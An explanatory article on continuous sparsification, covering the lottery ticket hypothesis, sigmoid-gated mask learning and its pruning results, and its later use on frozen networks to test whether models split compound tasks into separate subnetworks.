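# Continuous sparsification: learning masks to find subnetworks in neural networks

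## Pruning, masks and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Continuous sparsification is a method for finding a small part of a neural network that can do a job without the rest. It attaches an adjustable gate to every weight and hardens the gates during training until each one is either open or shut. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2019) introduced the method as a way to make networks smaller. From 2023, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick used it on networks that had already been trained, to find out which weights carry out which part of a task. Both uses grew out of pruning, which means deleting weights from a network, and most of the vocabulary comes from pruning too.

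### Masks and subnetworks

A neural network f(x; w) turns an input x into an output using a list of numbers w, called weights, which training adjusts. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones of the same length as w. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written m ⊙ w, sets some weights to zero and leaves a subnetwork f(x; m ⊙ w). For example, a toy network might multiply each of its four inputs by a weight and add up the results. If training leaves w = (2, −0.1, 0.5, 3), the mask m = (1, 0, 0, 1) gives m ⊙ w = (2, 0, 0, 3), and the second and third inputs no longer affect the output. The subnetwork's sparsity is the share of weights removed, here 50%. The mask doesn't change w itself, so different masks can be applied to the same weights.

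A good mask keeps few weights and still gives a low loss, the number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Savarese and colleagues write the two aims as one problem:

minimise over w and m: L(f(·; m ⊙ w)) + λ · ‖m‖₀

Here L is the loss, ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask, and λ is the penalty for each weight kept. Say λ is 0.01 and the full toy network has a loss of 0.100, for a total of 0.140. If dropping the second weight raises the loss to 0.104, the total falls to 0.134, so the deletion is worthwhile. If dropping the fourth weight raises the loss to 0.9, the total rises to 0.93, so the weight should stay. The term λ‖m‖₀ is called the ℓ0 penalty. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) explain that it is appealing because it is the same for large and small weights, so it doesn't push the remaining weights to shrink.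 The more common ℓ1 penalty does shrink them, because it grows with the sizes of the weights.

The problem is impossible to solve exactly at any realistic size. Each weight is either kept or removed, so a network with d weights has 2^d possible masks. The toy network has only 16, few enough to try them all. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this literature, has about 274,000 weights, so its number of possible masks has more than 80,000 digits. Fixing the sparsity in advance cuts the toy network's 16 masks to 6, but Arora and Teuscher (2025) point out in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* that any network of interest still has too many masks to search.

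Weights interact, so testing them one at a time, which would take only 274,000 trials, can miss weights that could be removed together. Suppose the first two inputs of a toy network are always equal and their weights are 2 and −2. Removing either weight changes the output, but removing both changes nothing. Arora and Teuscher examined SNIP and GraSP, two popular methods that score each weight separately, on an image classifier called VGG-16. At high sparsity, these methods could do worse than simply deleting the smallest weights, even on the quantity the scores were meant to optimise.

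Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, cannot directly learn a mask of 0s and 1s. It adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so it needs a slope to follow, and a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful slope. Representing the choice with an ordinary number s, so that the weight is on when s is positive and off when s is negative, does not fix this. Moving s from 0.3 to 0.2 changes nothing, so the slope there is zero, and at s = 0 the output jumps. One solution is to replace the switch with something smoother. Louizos and colleagues use random gates, while Savarese and colleagues use a sigmoid curve that steepens during training. The older approach is to rank the weights by a rule of thumb instead of trying to solve the problem.

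### Magnitude pruning

The usual method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that a small weight contributes little to the output. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold, then retrained the remaining ones. They cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with its error rate unchanged at 42.8%. Without retraining, accuracy began to drop when about a third of the connections were left, whereas with retraining it held until about a tenth were left. The small weights therefore contributed something, since the others had to adjust to make up for their loss.

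Long before 2015, researchers had challenged the assumption that a weight's magnitude measures its importance. Le Cun, Denker and Solla objected to it in 1990 and proposed using second derivatives to estimate how much the training error would rise if a given weight were removed. Three years later, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork warned that magnitude methods often remove the wrong weights, because small ones can be necessary for low error. In the toy network, for example, the smallest weight is −0.1, but it dominates the output if the second input runs into the thousands while the others stay near 1.

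The objection matters more for large language models. Magnitude pruning gets markedly worse on them at high sparsity, according to *Thanos* (2025), and methods that use a small sample of data consistently beat it. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Some language models contain a few "super weights", single weights whose removal wrecks the model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), zeroing super weights at positions known from earlier work caused catastrophic damage in all five models tested. For five other models, the experimenters had no known positions and relied on magnitude alone. Zeroing the largest weights in the same type of layer had no measurable effect on those models.

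### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If nine tenths of a network's weights can be removed after training, training only the smaller network from the start would save computation. Up to 2018, however, pruned networks trained from scratch were less accurate than the originals. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) traced much of this difficulty to the starting weights. Earlier attempts had given the pruned network new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin instead returned each surviving weight to the value it had before the full network was trained.

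Their hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from its original starting values, can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. In the notation above, this holds for some mask m with ‖m‖₀ far smaller than d. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its random starting values happened to be ones from which it could learn.

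On LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network did. Accuracy fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights were left. A control experiment kept the mask but redrew the starting values. With 21% of the weights, the ticket with its original starting values learned 2.51 times as fast as the one with redrawn values and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the mask alone does not explain the result.

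Liu and colleagues had reported contrary evidence. After pruning up to 80% of VGG-19, a larger classifier, and redrawing its starting values, they still matched the original accuracy. Frankle and Carbin reproduced this result. They argued that a network with plenty of spare weights can still train well from a bad draw of starting values, and that these values begin to matter at higher sparsity. They found winning tickets in VGG-19 with up to 98.5% of the weights removed. Their explanation seems right, though it makes the hypothesis interesting only beyond some sparsity that differs from network to network.

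The procedure for finding tickets is iterative magnitude pruning, or IMP:

1. Give the network random weights and a mask of all ones.
2. Train the masked network to the end.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the weights that remain, by setting their mask entries to zero.
4. Rewind the survivors to the values they had at the start.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network is sparse enough.

Each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, leaving 80%, then 64%, then 51%. Ten rounds leave about 11%, and it takes 19 to get down to 1.4%. Every round is a complete training run. For ResNet-20 at 1.4%, Arora and Teuscher give a total of 3,058 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 160 for a method that prunes first and trains once. IMP derives the mask from the trained weights and then applies it to the untrained ones, so finding a ticket requires the training that the ticket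 was supposed to save.

The original procedure failed on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran it on ResNet-50, a classifier for the large ImageNet collection of photographs. The subnetwork's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points below the full network's, hardly better than with a random mask. They then changed step 4 to rewind the weights to a checkpoint from slightly later in training, about the fifth epoch for ResNet-50, and the resulting subnetworks reached full accuracy. They called these "matching" subnetworks rather than winning tickets, since weights that have already had some training are no longer a lucky random draw. A winning ticket is a matching subnetwork whose checkpoint is step zero.

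They also offered a partial explanation for why the checkpoint matters. They trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same weights, fed them the data in different orders, and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error stays flat, both copies have settled in the same valley of the loss. At the highest sparsities they tested, subnetworks reached full accuracy only when the error stayed flat, which for the larger networks happened only when the copies started from weights saved some way into training. This is only a correlation, though a close one. None of this is needed at milder sparsity. In ResNet-20, even random masks matched the full network while more than 80% of the weights remained. Between 80% and 13.4%, only IMP's masks did, and below that nothing they tried worked.

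### The hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, researchers mostly accept that tickets exist but doubt that they are useful for training. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, judge the evidence for the hypothesis strong but say that it has not led to a practical method. They quote Frankle himself as saying in 2023, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes IMP as computationally intensive, and gets around this by adding it to systems that retrain repeatedly anyway.

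The hypothesis also had no proof in its original form when Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*. They showed that a very wide network can be compressed to a far narrower one that learns in the same way. Their construction keeps a subset of the neurons but also rescales their contributions, which a mask of zeros and ones cannot do.

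The useful information in a ticket's starting values seems to be almost entirely in their signs. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) tested different starting values with ResNet-50 masks that remove 90% of the weights. With a mask from one pruning method, the original sparse network scored 74.7% on ImageNet, while the same mask with fresh random values scored 70.6%. Giving each weight its learned sign and a random size brought the score back to 74.9%, whereas learned sizes with random signs gave only 70.9%. The importance of signs may help explain why a mask does badly on a newly initialised network. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) offers a geometric reason for the same failure, that the mask fits the valley belonging to the old starting point and not the new one.

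Two results from 2026 question how much the particular weights matter. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied small networks whose internal features they could read exactly. Winning tickets corresponded to places that, before training, were already close to the features the network would end up with. They conclude that tickets depend more on this hidden geometry than on which weights the subnetwork contains. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, a random subset of the weights is enough for one kind of reinforcement learning, provided the subset is not too small. Random subsets had done worse than IMP's on vision tasks, but the idea of a single winning ticket seems to describe large pretrained models poorly.

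### From pruning to interpretability

Having many good subnetworks is fine when the goal is a smaller network, since any of them will do. It is a problem for interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. They want to know which weights carry out a given function, and two different masks that both perform that function are competing answers.

Pruning minimises L over both the weights w and the mask m, so the surviving weights can adapt. In interpretability, the researcher freezes w and searches over m alone, with L now measuring performance on the function of interest. If the weights could still change, the search might train the function into the subnetwork instead of finding it there. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) similarly describes the broader search for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out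 an identifiable function, as a search for the smallest part of the model's computation that still performs a fixed task. It also notes that the result can be highly sensitive to the choice of performance measure and threshold.

Good overall scores are weaker evidence here than in pruning. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) compared three pruning methods on the language model gemma-2-2b, each removing half the weights. It compared them by checking sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into readable features. Magnitude pruning did the most damage in every layer. In the middle layers, one aggregate score stayed at 0.96 or above while scores on two finer tests collapsed.

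A more basic problem is that magnitude pruning can't find different subnetworks for different functions in a frozen network. The weights' magnitudes are fixed, so ranking by them gives the same mask for every function at a given sparsity. To get different masks, the search has to use each function's own loss.

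## How the mask is learned, and how well it prunes

Continuous sparsification learns the mask from the loss by training a smooth gate for each weight and sharpening it until it acts like an on/off switch.

### From switch to gate

Each weight has a mask parameter s, and the final mask is m = H(s), where the step function H jumps from 0 to 1 at s = 0. During training, Savarese and colleagues replace H(s) with a soft mask:

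σ(βs) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at s = 0. The inverse temperature β sets its steepness. As β grows without limit, the curve turns into the step function. Putting the soft mask into the pruning problem gives the objective:

L(f(·; σ(βs) ⊙ w)) + λ · ‖σ(βs)‖₁

Here ‖σ(βs)‖₁ is the sum of all the gate values. Once every gate is 0 or 1, that sum is just the number of weights kept, so the penalty becomes the ℓ0 penalty. Gradient descent adjusts w and s together over T steps while β rises from 1 to a final value β(T):

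β(t) = β(T)^(t/T)

With β(T) = 200, β is about 14 halfway through training and 53 after three quarters of it. Three gates whose parameters stayed fixed would harden like this:

| s | Gate at β = 1 | Gate at β = 14 | Gate at β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.99995 |
| −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At the end of training, the gate for s = 0.001 is still only about 0.55. The method therefore sets the final mask by the sign of s instead of the gate's value, and keeps this weight because s is positive. A ticket needs a binary mask because a gate of 0.55 would also carry learned information about how large the weight should be.

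The gradient for a single mask parameter shows when learning happens. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the gated weight, the gradient for s is

βσ(1 − σ) · (g·w + λ)

The first factor is the slope of the gate. At s = 0.05, the slope is 0.25 when β = 1 and about 3.1 when β = 14. It peaks at about 4.5 near β = 31, then falls to 0.009 at β = 200. Gates whose s has moved away from zero therefore stop learning on their own as β grows. Undecided gates, with s close to zero, keep learning for longer. At s = 0.001, the slope is still about 50 when β = 200. A higher β(T) makes the mask settle earlier in training, and Savarese and colleagues recommend values of 150 to 200.

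The smooth problem is not equivalent to the original one. In his doctoral thesis, *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning*, Savarese (2025) names two sources of error. First, the method minimises the loss while β is still finite, whereas the exact problem sends β to infinity first, so in general the method optimises only a lower bound on the true objective. For example, a gate of 0.1 on a weight of 20 has the same effect as an open gate on a weight of 2, but incurs a tenth of the penalty. (Freezing the weights rules out this particular trade.) Second, sharper gates make the problem harder to optimise, yet the method takes no extra steps when the gates are sharper. Savarese also lists other S-shaped curves that would work in place of the sigmoid, though he did not test them.

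### Running several rounds

For ticket search, the method repeats this process in rounds. Each round starts with β back at 1, since otherwise the gates would stay too steep to learn. The weights carry over from round to round without rewinding, and the mask parameters follow this rule:

s ← min(β(T) · s(T), s(0))

Here s(0) is the initial value of every mask parameter, and s(T) is a parameter's value at the end of the round. With s(0) = 0.05 and β(T) = 200, a kept weight with s(T) = 0.2 has a product of 40, so the rule resets its parameter to 0.05, and the next round can either keep or remove the weight. A removed weight with s(T) = −0.03 has a product of −6, which the rule keeps as the new parameter value. Its gate therefore starts the next round at 0.0025, nearly shut. Without the multiplication by β(T), the gate would start at 0.49, and the previous round's decision to remove the weight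 would be lost.

### Where the sparsity comes from

In the derivation, λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and size, but in practice it had very little effect. Savarese and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 10⁻⁸ on ResNet-20 and saw almost no change in sparsity or accuracy, apart from slightly higher sparsity in one of three settings. Lowering s(0) from 0.3 to −0.3, by contrast, steadily reduced the share of weights left.

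The size of the penalty explains most of this. With 274,000 weights and λ = 10⁻⁸, the whole penalty is below 0.003 even if every gate is fully open. At λ = 0, there is no penalty for keeping a weight. The sparsity must then come from the gates' initial values and from which gates the loss pushes across zero before they harden. If s(0) is −0.3, every weight will be removed unless the loss pushes its s above zero. So although the method is derived as an approximation to ℓ0 regularisation, the ℓ0 penalty is not what removes the weights at these settings. The study didn't test larger penalties, which could well matter more.

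Jia and Rinard (2023) found similar evidence with a different method. In *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, they trained masks with λ set to 0 or 10⁻⁷ and still reached up to 97% sparsity, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

However, no setting directly fixes the sparsity, so someone who wants exactly 95% has to try several values of s(0). The steady relationship between s(0) and sparsity at least allows a binary search. Sakamoto and Sato (2022) find the same gap in their theoretical analysis, *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective*. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds a model's error on new data by its training loss plus a penalty for moving away from a prior chosen in advance. They show that the objective of continuous sparsification approximates such a bound after three simplifications. One of these drops the term that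 pulls the mask towards a target sparsity.

Savarese and colleagues also tried a sequential version that removes a fixed fraction of the weights each round, starting with the lowest s. It restores control over sparsity and looked competitive with IMP, but its tickets were considerably worse than the standard version's.

### Random masks and hard masks

Earlier ℓ0 methods made the mask random. In the simplest version, each weight has a probability of being kept, and training draws a new mask of zeros and ones on every pass. Drawing a 0 or a 1 isn't differentiable, so these methods use a straight-through gradient. They compute the output with the hard mask, then calculate the gradient as if the hard step weren't there. The hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues don't need this approximation. They add random noise to s, pass the result through a sigmoid, stretch it slightly beyond the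 range from 0 to 1, and clip it. Many gates are then exactly 0 or 1, while the rest still have a gradient.

In both versions, the same input gives different outputs from one pass to the next, which makes the gradients noisy. The finished network also needs one fixed mask, which may behave differently from the random ones it trained with. When Savarese and colleagues fixed the hard concrete mask in the way its inventors suggest, accuracy at sparsities above 90% fell to roughly chance. Sampling several masks and keeping the best one helped a great deal, but the method still did worse than the others.

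The most direct test of the difference used Conv-6, a six-layer image classifier whose random weights are never trained. The task was to find a "supermask", a mask that is enough to make the untrained network accurate. IMP is unsuited to this task because it could only delete the weights that happened to start out small. Continuous sparsification found masks that reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, while keeping a quarter of the weights or fewer. The rival method, which drew random masks and used straight-through gradients, found no competitive masks that removed more than half of the weights. It also learned more slowly, even though its mask parameters had a learning rate of 100, compared with 0.0003 for continuous sparsification.

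Savarese and colleagues credit the deterministic gates for this result. But the comparison changed two things, since the rival method used both random masks and straight-through gradients. Later work suggests that a method can work well with either one alone. Jia and Rinard's BinMask is deterministic but uses straight-through gradients, and it applies the hard mask H(s) throughout training. They compared it with ProbMask, a leading random method, on two image classifiers. ProbMask's accuracy dropped sharply unless they fine-tuned the weights under a fixed mask, which BinMask didn't need. BinMask was worse in a few settings on the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, but better in every high-sparsity case.

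The opposite combination, random gates with a true slope, has also worked. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reports 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-50 with frozen random weights after removing 91.5% of them. Edge-popup, an older method that uses straight-through gradients, reached similar accuracy with only 50% of the weights removed. Arora and Teuscher likewise use noisy sigmoid gates, on weights frozen shortly after the start of training, and come close to IMP's accuracy. They criticise straight-through gradients because they are biased and leave many weights out of the search.

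Hard concrete gates also have a true slope, so something else must explain their poor results in 2020. One possibility is that the weights were trained at the same time as the mask and had to adapt as it changed. In both of the later successes, the weights were fixed during the search.

### The results of 2020

Savarese and colleagues searched for tickets on CIFAR-10, using the weights from epoch 2 as the checkpoint, and compared the sparsest matching subnetworks each method found. The full ResNet-20 scored 90.55% and the full VGG-16 scored 92.35%.

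| Method | ResNet-20: weights left | ResNet-20: accuracy | VGG-16: weights left | VGG-16: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMP | 20.9% | 90.57% | 1.8% | 92.36% |
| IMP without rewinding | 16.7% | 91.00% | 1.8% | 92.56% |
| Continuous sparsification | 12.3% | 91.43% | 1.7% | 93.35% |

On VGG-16 the methods find subnetworks of the same size, and continuous sparsification's is about one percentage point more accurate. On ResNet-20 its subnetwork is much smaller, but IMP without rewinding is the fairer comparison, since continuous sparsification doesn't rewind between rounds either. Using that comparison removes about half of the gap in size. The IMP baseline may also have been weak, since Frankle and colleagues found that IMP's masks still matched the full ResNet-20 with 13.4% of the weights left, close to the 12.3% here.

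The methods also delete different weights. When both pruned VGG-16 to 94.19% sparsity in one round, continuous sparsification pruned the earliest layers about twice as heavily as IMP. Both subnetworks stayed above 91% accuracy.

In ordinary pruning, where the surviving weights keep their trained values and are then fine-tuned, continuous sparsification had a larger lead. It removed 94.4% of ResNet-20's weights while staying within 2% of the full network's accuracy. The next best method, a gradual form of magnitude pruning, removed 86%, and hard concrete gates removed only 13.6%.

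Continuous sparsification's most striking result was with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it reached 66.8% accuracy at 98.9% sparsity. STR, which learns a size threshold below which weights become zero, reached 54.8% at 98.8% sparsity, and gradual magnitude pruning reached 44.8% at 99%. Savarese and colleagues warn that the comparison is complicated by differences in learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs. The schedule alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point gap, but it might explain the smaller leads at 90% sparsity.

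Whether continuous sparsification is faster than IMP depends on how many machines are available. One search takes five rounds of 85 epochs, or 425 epochs, whatever sparsity results. The experiments used 11 searches with different values of s(0) to cover a range of sparsities. These take the time of 425 epochs if run in parallel, or 4,675 if run one after another. A single IMP run of 30 rounds takes 2,550 epochs and yields 30 tickets at known sparsities. The extra mask parameters also make each epoch of continuous sparsification about 10% slower.

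### Training the mask and the weights together

Part of the success of such methods may come from training two numbers for every weight. *Mask in the Mirror* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2025) analyses a network whose effective weights are x = m·w, where m and w can take any value. Weight decay, a standard penalty on squared size, shrinks both. When training takes very small steps, the loss moves x at a speed proportional to m² + w². Weight decay gradually evens out m² and w², and once they are equal, this factor is 2|x|, so the loss barely moves weights near zero but strongly affects large ones.

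The effect changes during training. Early on it resembles an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero. Later it resembles an L1 penalty, which favours solutions with many zero weights. The network can therefore learn the task first and become sparse afterwards. PILoT, a method by Jacobs and Burkholz, controls the timing of this shift. On ImageNet it reached 64.1% accuracy at 98.2% sparsity, against 62.7% for spred, an earlier method with the same m·w form but constant weight decay.

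They present the analysis as relevant to continuous sparsification, but their theorem doesn't cover it exactly, because the sigmoid keeps each gate between 0 and 1 and Savarese and colleagues apply no weight decay to s.

The shift from L2 to L1 cannot occur when the weights are frozen. If w is fixed, x = m·w moves at a speed proportional to w², which stays constant throughout training. A sigmoid gate multiplies this speed by a factor that depends on the gate's slope, but that is the hardening described earlier, not an effect of training m and w together. Good pruning results with trainable weights are therefore weak evidence about how sparse a mask on a frozen network will be. The Conv-6 experiment is better evidence, though its weights were random rather than trained.

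### Where the method stands now

It is hard to tell how continuous sparsification ranks today, because recent comparisons tend to leave it out. Arora and Teuscher omit it from their table of pruning methods for ResNet-20. They consider IMP, with late enough rewinding, still the most accurate method at any given sparsity, which conflicts with the 2020 results. In their tests with 1.44% of the weights left, IMP reached 80.9% accuracy, and their own method reached 80.3% with about a tenth of the training. With 0.7% of the weights left, their method was more accurate than IMP, at 74.0% compared with 68.3%.

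Jacobs and Burkholz also leave continuous sparsification out of their ImageNet table, but their paper and the continuous sparsification paper include the same STR results, which allows a rough comparison. At about 95% sparsity, continuous sparsification scored 72.4% in 2020 and PILoT scored 71.3% in 2025. At about 98%, the scores were 70.0% and 64.1%. The older method is ahead on these figures, but the training setups differed, so a proper ranking would require running both methods under the same conditions.

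Recent methods still use the basic recipe. *SPAR* (2026), which prunes models that control robots from images and instructions, uses sigmoid gates, raises the inverse temperature from 1 to 10, and takes the sign at the end. Its masks cover whole channels instead of single weights, and it adds a penalty that steers the mask towards a chosen size, which the original method lacked. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) keeps the random gates but hardens them gradually and also takes the sign at the end. According to *SparseForge* (2026), which prunes large language models, forcing gates to 0 or 1 causes a large error if many are still half open late in training, so it pushes them towards those values beforehand.

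All of these rankings rely on accuracy, but a subnetwork can match the full model's accuracy and still behave differently. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) examined tickets from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At 50% sparsity, their average accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of the full network's, but they responded differently from the full network to corrupted images and to images unlike the training data.

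## Testing whether trained networks split a task into parts

Many tasks combine simpler rules. To check that a picture shows one shape inside another and touching it, a person can check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers. A network trained on such pictures might do the same. It might instead learn to recognize the right pictures as a whole, without learning either rule separately. Both networks could be equally accurate, so we can't distinguish them by their test scores.

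Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, trace the question to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because human thought is built from reusable parts. Most modern benchmarks test only whether a model can handle new combinations. On SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "jump twice", models can score well through simple modelling tricks, without any structured representation. Learning masks on a frozen model is a way to look for the reusable parts themselves.

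### Two earlier methods

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this by learning masks with random gates and straight-through gradients. They trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers (modulo 100), with an extra input to choose the operation. They then froze its weights and learned one mask on additions and another on multiplications. The masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network with the addition mask applied received a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers instead.

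Another network had to add two pairs of numbers and could have used the same weights for both. The masks for the two pairs barely overlapped. Csordás and colleagues then inverted the first pair's mask, deleting the weights it had kept and restoring the others. A feedforward network's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% on the first pair but only to 94% on the second, because it had learned addition separately for each pair. They concluded that networks tend to use different weights for different functions but fail to reuse weights for the same function. On SCAN, they also found weights that served only particular combinations of commands, which they took as a sign that the solution was not compositional.

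A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test whether the model represents something, such as parts of speech. But the classifier may learn the task by itself. To address this problem, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used hard concrete gates to find a subnetwork of BERT, a pretrained language model, that could do the task with a simple output layer on top. On dependency parsing, working out how the words in a sentence relate grammatically, the subnetwork scored 86.9% and the usual kind of probe scored 76.7%.

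### The odd-one-out test

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (*Break It Down*, 2023) replaced the random masks with continuous sparsification and looked for a property they call structural compositionality. A network has this property if it solves a compound task with separate subnetworks for the task's subroutines. This is a weaker requirement than Csordás and colleagues', since a network that learned addition twice could still meet it.

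One of their tasks combines "inside" and "contact". Each example has four images, and each image has two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks the rule, and the network has to pick it out. The test for "inside" then goes as follows:

1. Train a network, the base model, on the compound task.
2. Freeze its weights w and train only the mask parameters s, on examples where "inside" alone decides the answer. The odd image is the one with no shape inside the other, whether or not the shapes touch.
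3. Apply the finished mask m and test the subnetwork m ⊙ w on two kinds of example. In one kind the odd image breaks only "inside", and in the other it breaks only "contact".
4. Invert the mask and test the remaining weights, (1 − m) ⊙ w, on the same two kinds.

The whole procedure is then repeated for "contact".

Suppose the base model has a separate part for "inside", and the mask isolates it. When the odd image breaks only "contact", all four images have one shape inside the other. A subnetwork that can detect only "inside" can't tell them apart, so its accuracy should be at chance, 25%. Inverting the mask should reverse this, because the remaining weights can still detect "contact" but not "inside".

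| Base model | Weights tested | Odd image breaks "inside" | Odd image breaks "contact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | "Inside" subnetwork | High | Low |
| Compositional | Everything else | Low | High |
| Non-compositional | "Inside" subnetwork | About equal | About equal |
| Non-compositional | Everything else | About equal | About equal |

The subnetwork has to be small for this test to work. A mask that kept nearly every weight would leave both subroutines intact, and its inverse would leave a network that could perform neither. The test therefore uses an ℓ0 penalty, even though the goal is not to compress the network.

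Two more visual tasks paired each of these rules with "number", a rule about how many shapes an image contains. Lepori and colleagues ran all three tasks on ResNet-50 and on Wide ResNet-50, a version with more channels per layer. They also tried a vision transformer (ViT) but excluded it because it never learned the compound tasks. One of the ResNet-50 models they kept reached only 75.9% accuracy.

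The language experiments used BERT-Small, a smaller version of BERT, with sentences in place of images. One task was subject–verb agreement. "The key near the doors is old" follows the rule, and the odd one out might have a plural subject or a plural verb. The subroutines are recognising the number of the subject and that of the verb. The other task was number agreement between a reflexive pronoun, such as "himself", and the noun it refers to.

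### What the masks found

The tests covered two vision models on three tasks each and one language model on two tasks. Each task has two subroutines, which gives 16 cases. In all 16, the subnetwork did better on its own subroutine than on the other one. Inverting the mask gave a weaker result. The remaining weights did significantly better on the other subroutine, at p = .05, in only eight of the 16 cases. Chance alone would produce about one such case, so the effect is real in at least some of these networks.

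An ablation may fail because the two subroutines share weights, so that removing one damages both, or because the network contains a spare copy of the subroutine being removed. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a toy transformer in which either of two components is enough to produce the output. Subnetwork probing found only one of them. Similarly, if a mask catches one copy of "inside" and misses the other, the remaining weights can still detect "inside", and the ablation shows no effect even though the network has separate parts for the two subroutines. Accuracy after ablation helps to distinguish these explanations, since it should be poor on both subroutines if they share weights and good on both if there is a spare copy.

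The subnetworks also ranged in size from about 0.2% of the masked weights to over 40%. The ablation test is harder to pass when the subnetwork is large, because removing 40% of the weights could easily damage functions unrelated to the subroutine.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether repeated searches of one ResNet-50 found the same weights. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. IoU is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that keep none of the same weights.

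| Masks compared | IoU |
|---|---|
| "Inside" with "inside" | 0.96–0.99 |
| "Number" with "number" | 0.13–0.52 |
| "Inside" with "number" | 0.03–0.32 |

The "inside" masks are nearly identical, but the "number" masks vary so much that some pairs of them overlap less than some pairs of one "inside" mask and one "number" mask. Overlap also depends on mask size. Two random masks would have an IoU of 0.25 if each kept 40% of the weights, but only 0.005 if each kept 1%. Even so, several different sets of weights seem to work for "number", so it makes little sense to speak of a single "number" subnetwork in this model.

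*Circuit Compositions* (2024), which used continuous sparsification on a different kind of model component, reports an IoU of 1.0 between masks from different random seeds. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. A search of its last few layers, which had only three units each, found 3,209 valid circuits. A method that always returns the same mask may therefore just be finding the same one of many valid circuits each time.

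Lepori and colleagues also compared models trained from scratch with models that started from pretrained weights. Pretraining made the separation clearer in the language models but not in the vision models.

### Finding a function or creating one

The 16 out of 16 is the weaker evidence, although it looks like the strongest result, because a mask can make a network do something it never learned to do. The supermasks found in Conv-6's random weights are one example, and *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) cites theoretical results suggesting that masking random weights can work as well as training them. With millions of weights to switch on or off, some combination will often do the task by chance, and gradient descent is good at finding it.

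Cao and colleagues had already tested for this by resetting BERT's weights to random values and running the same search. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Task | Pretrained BERT | Random weights, original word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

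The part-of-speech score is very weak evidence about BERT's encoder, since a random encoder scores only six points lower. The word embeddings, BERT's initial representations of each word, help a lot with this task because many words are nearly always the same part of speech. For parsing, the gap is more than 30 points, so the pretrained weights must contribute something the mask can't easily replace.

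The risk also depends on the number of switches. Cao and colleagues usually masked whole neurons, but they also tried a single switch for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, and the subnetwork still did well on part-of-speech tagging and parsing. Masking every weight in those matrices separately would take over 42 million switches. Lepori and colleagues masked individual weights, which gives the search the most freedom to create a new function.

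In the random-network control, even masks on untrained networks produced working subnetworks, so the argument has to rest on the ablation. This is reasonable because the loss rewards the mask only for performing "inside" with few weights, and doesn't reward the weights that remain after ablation for detecting contact. If those weights can detect contact anyway, the ability was probably there before the search began. In an untrained network, they should have no such ability.

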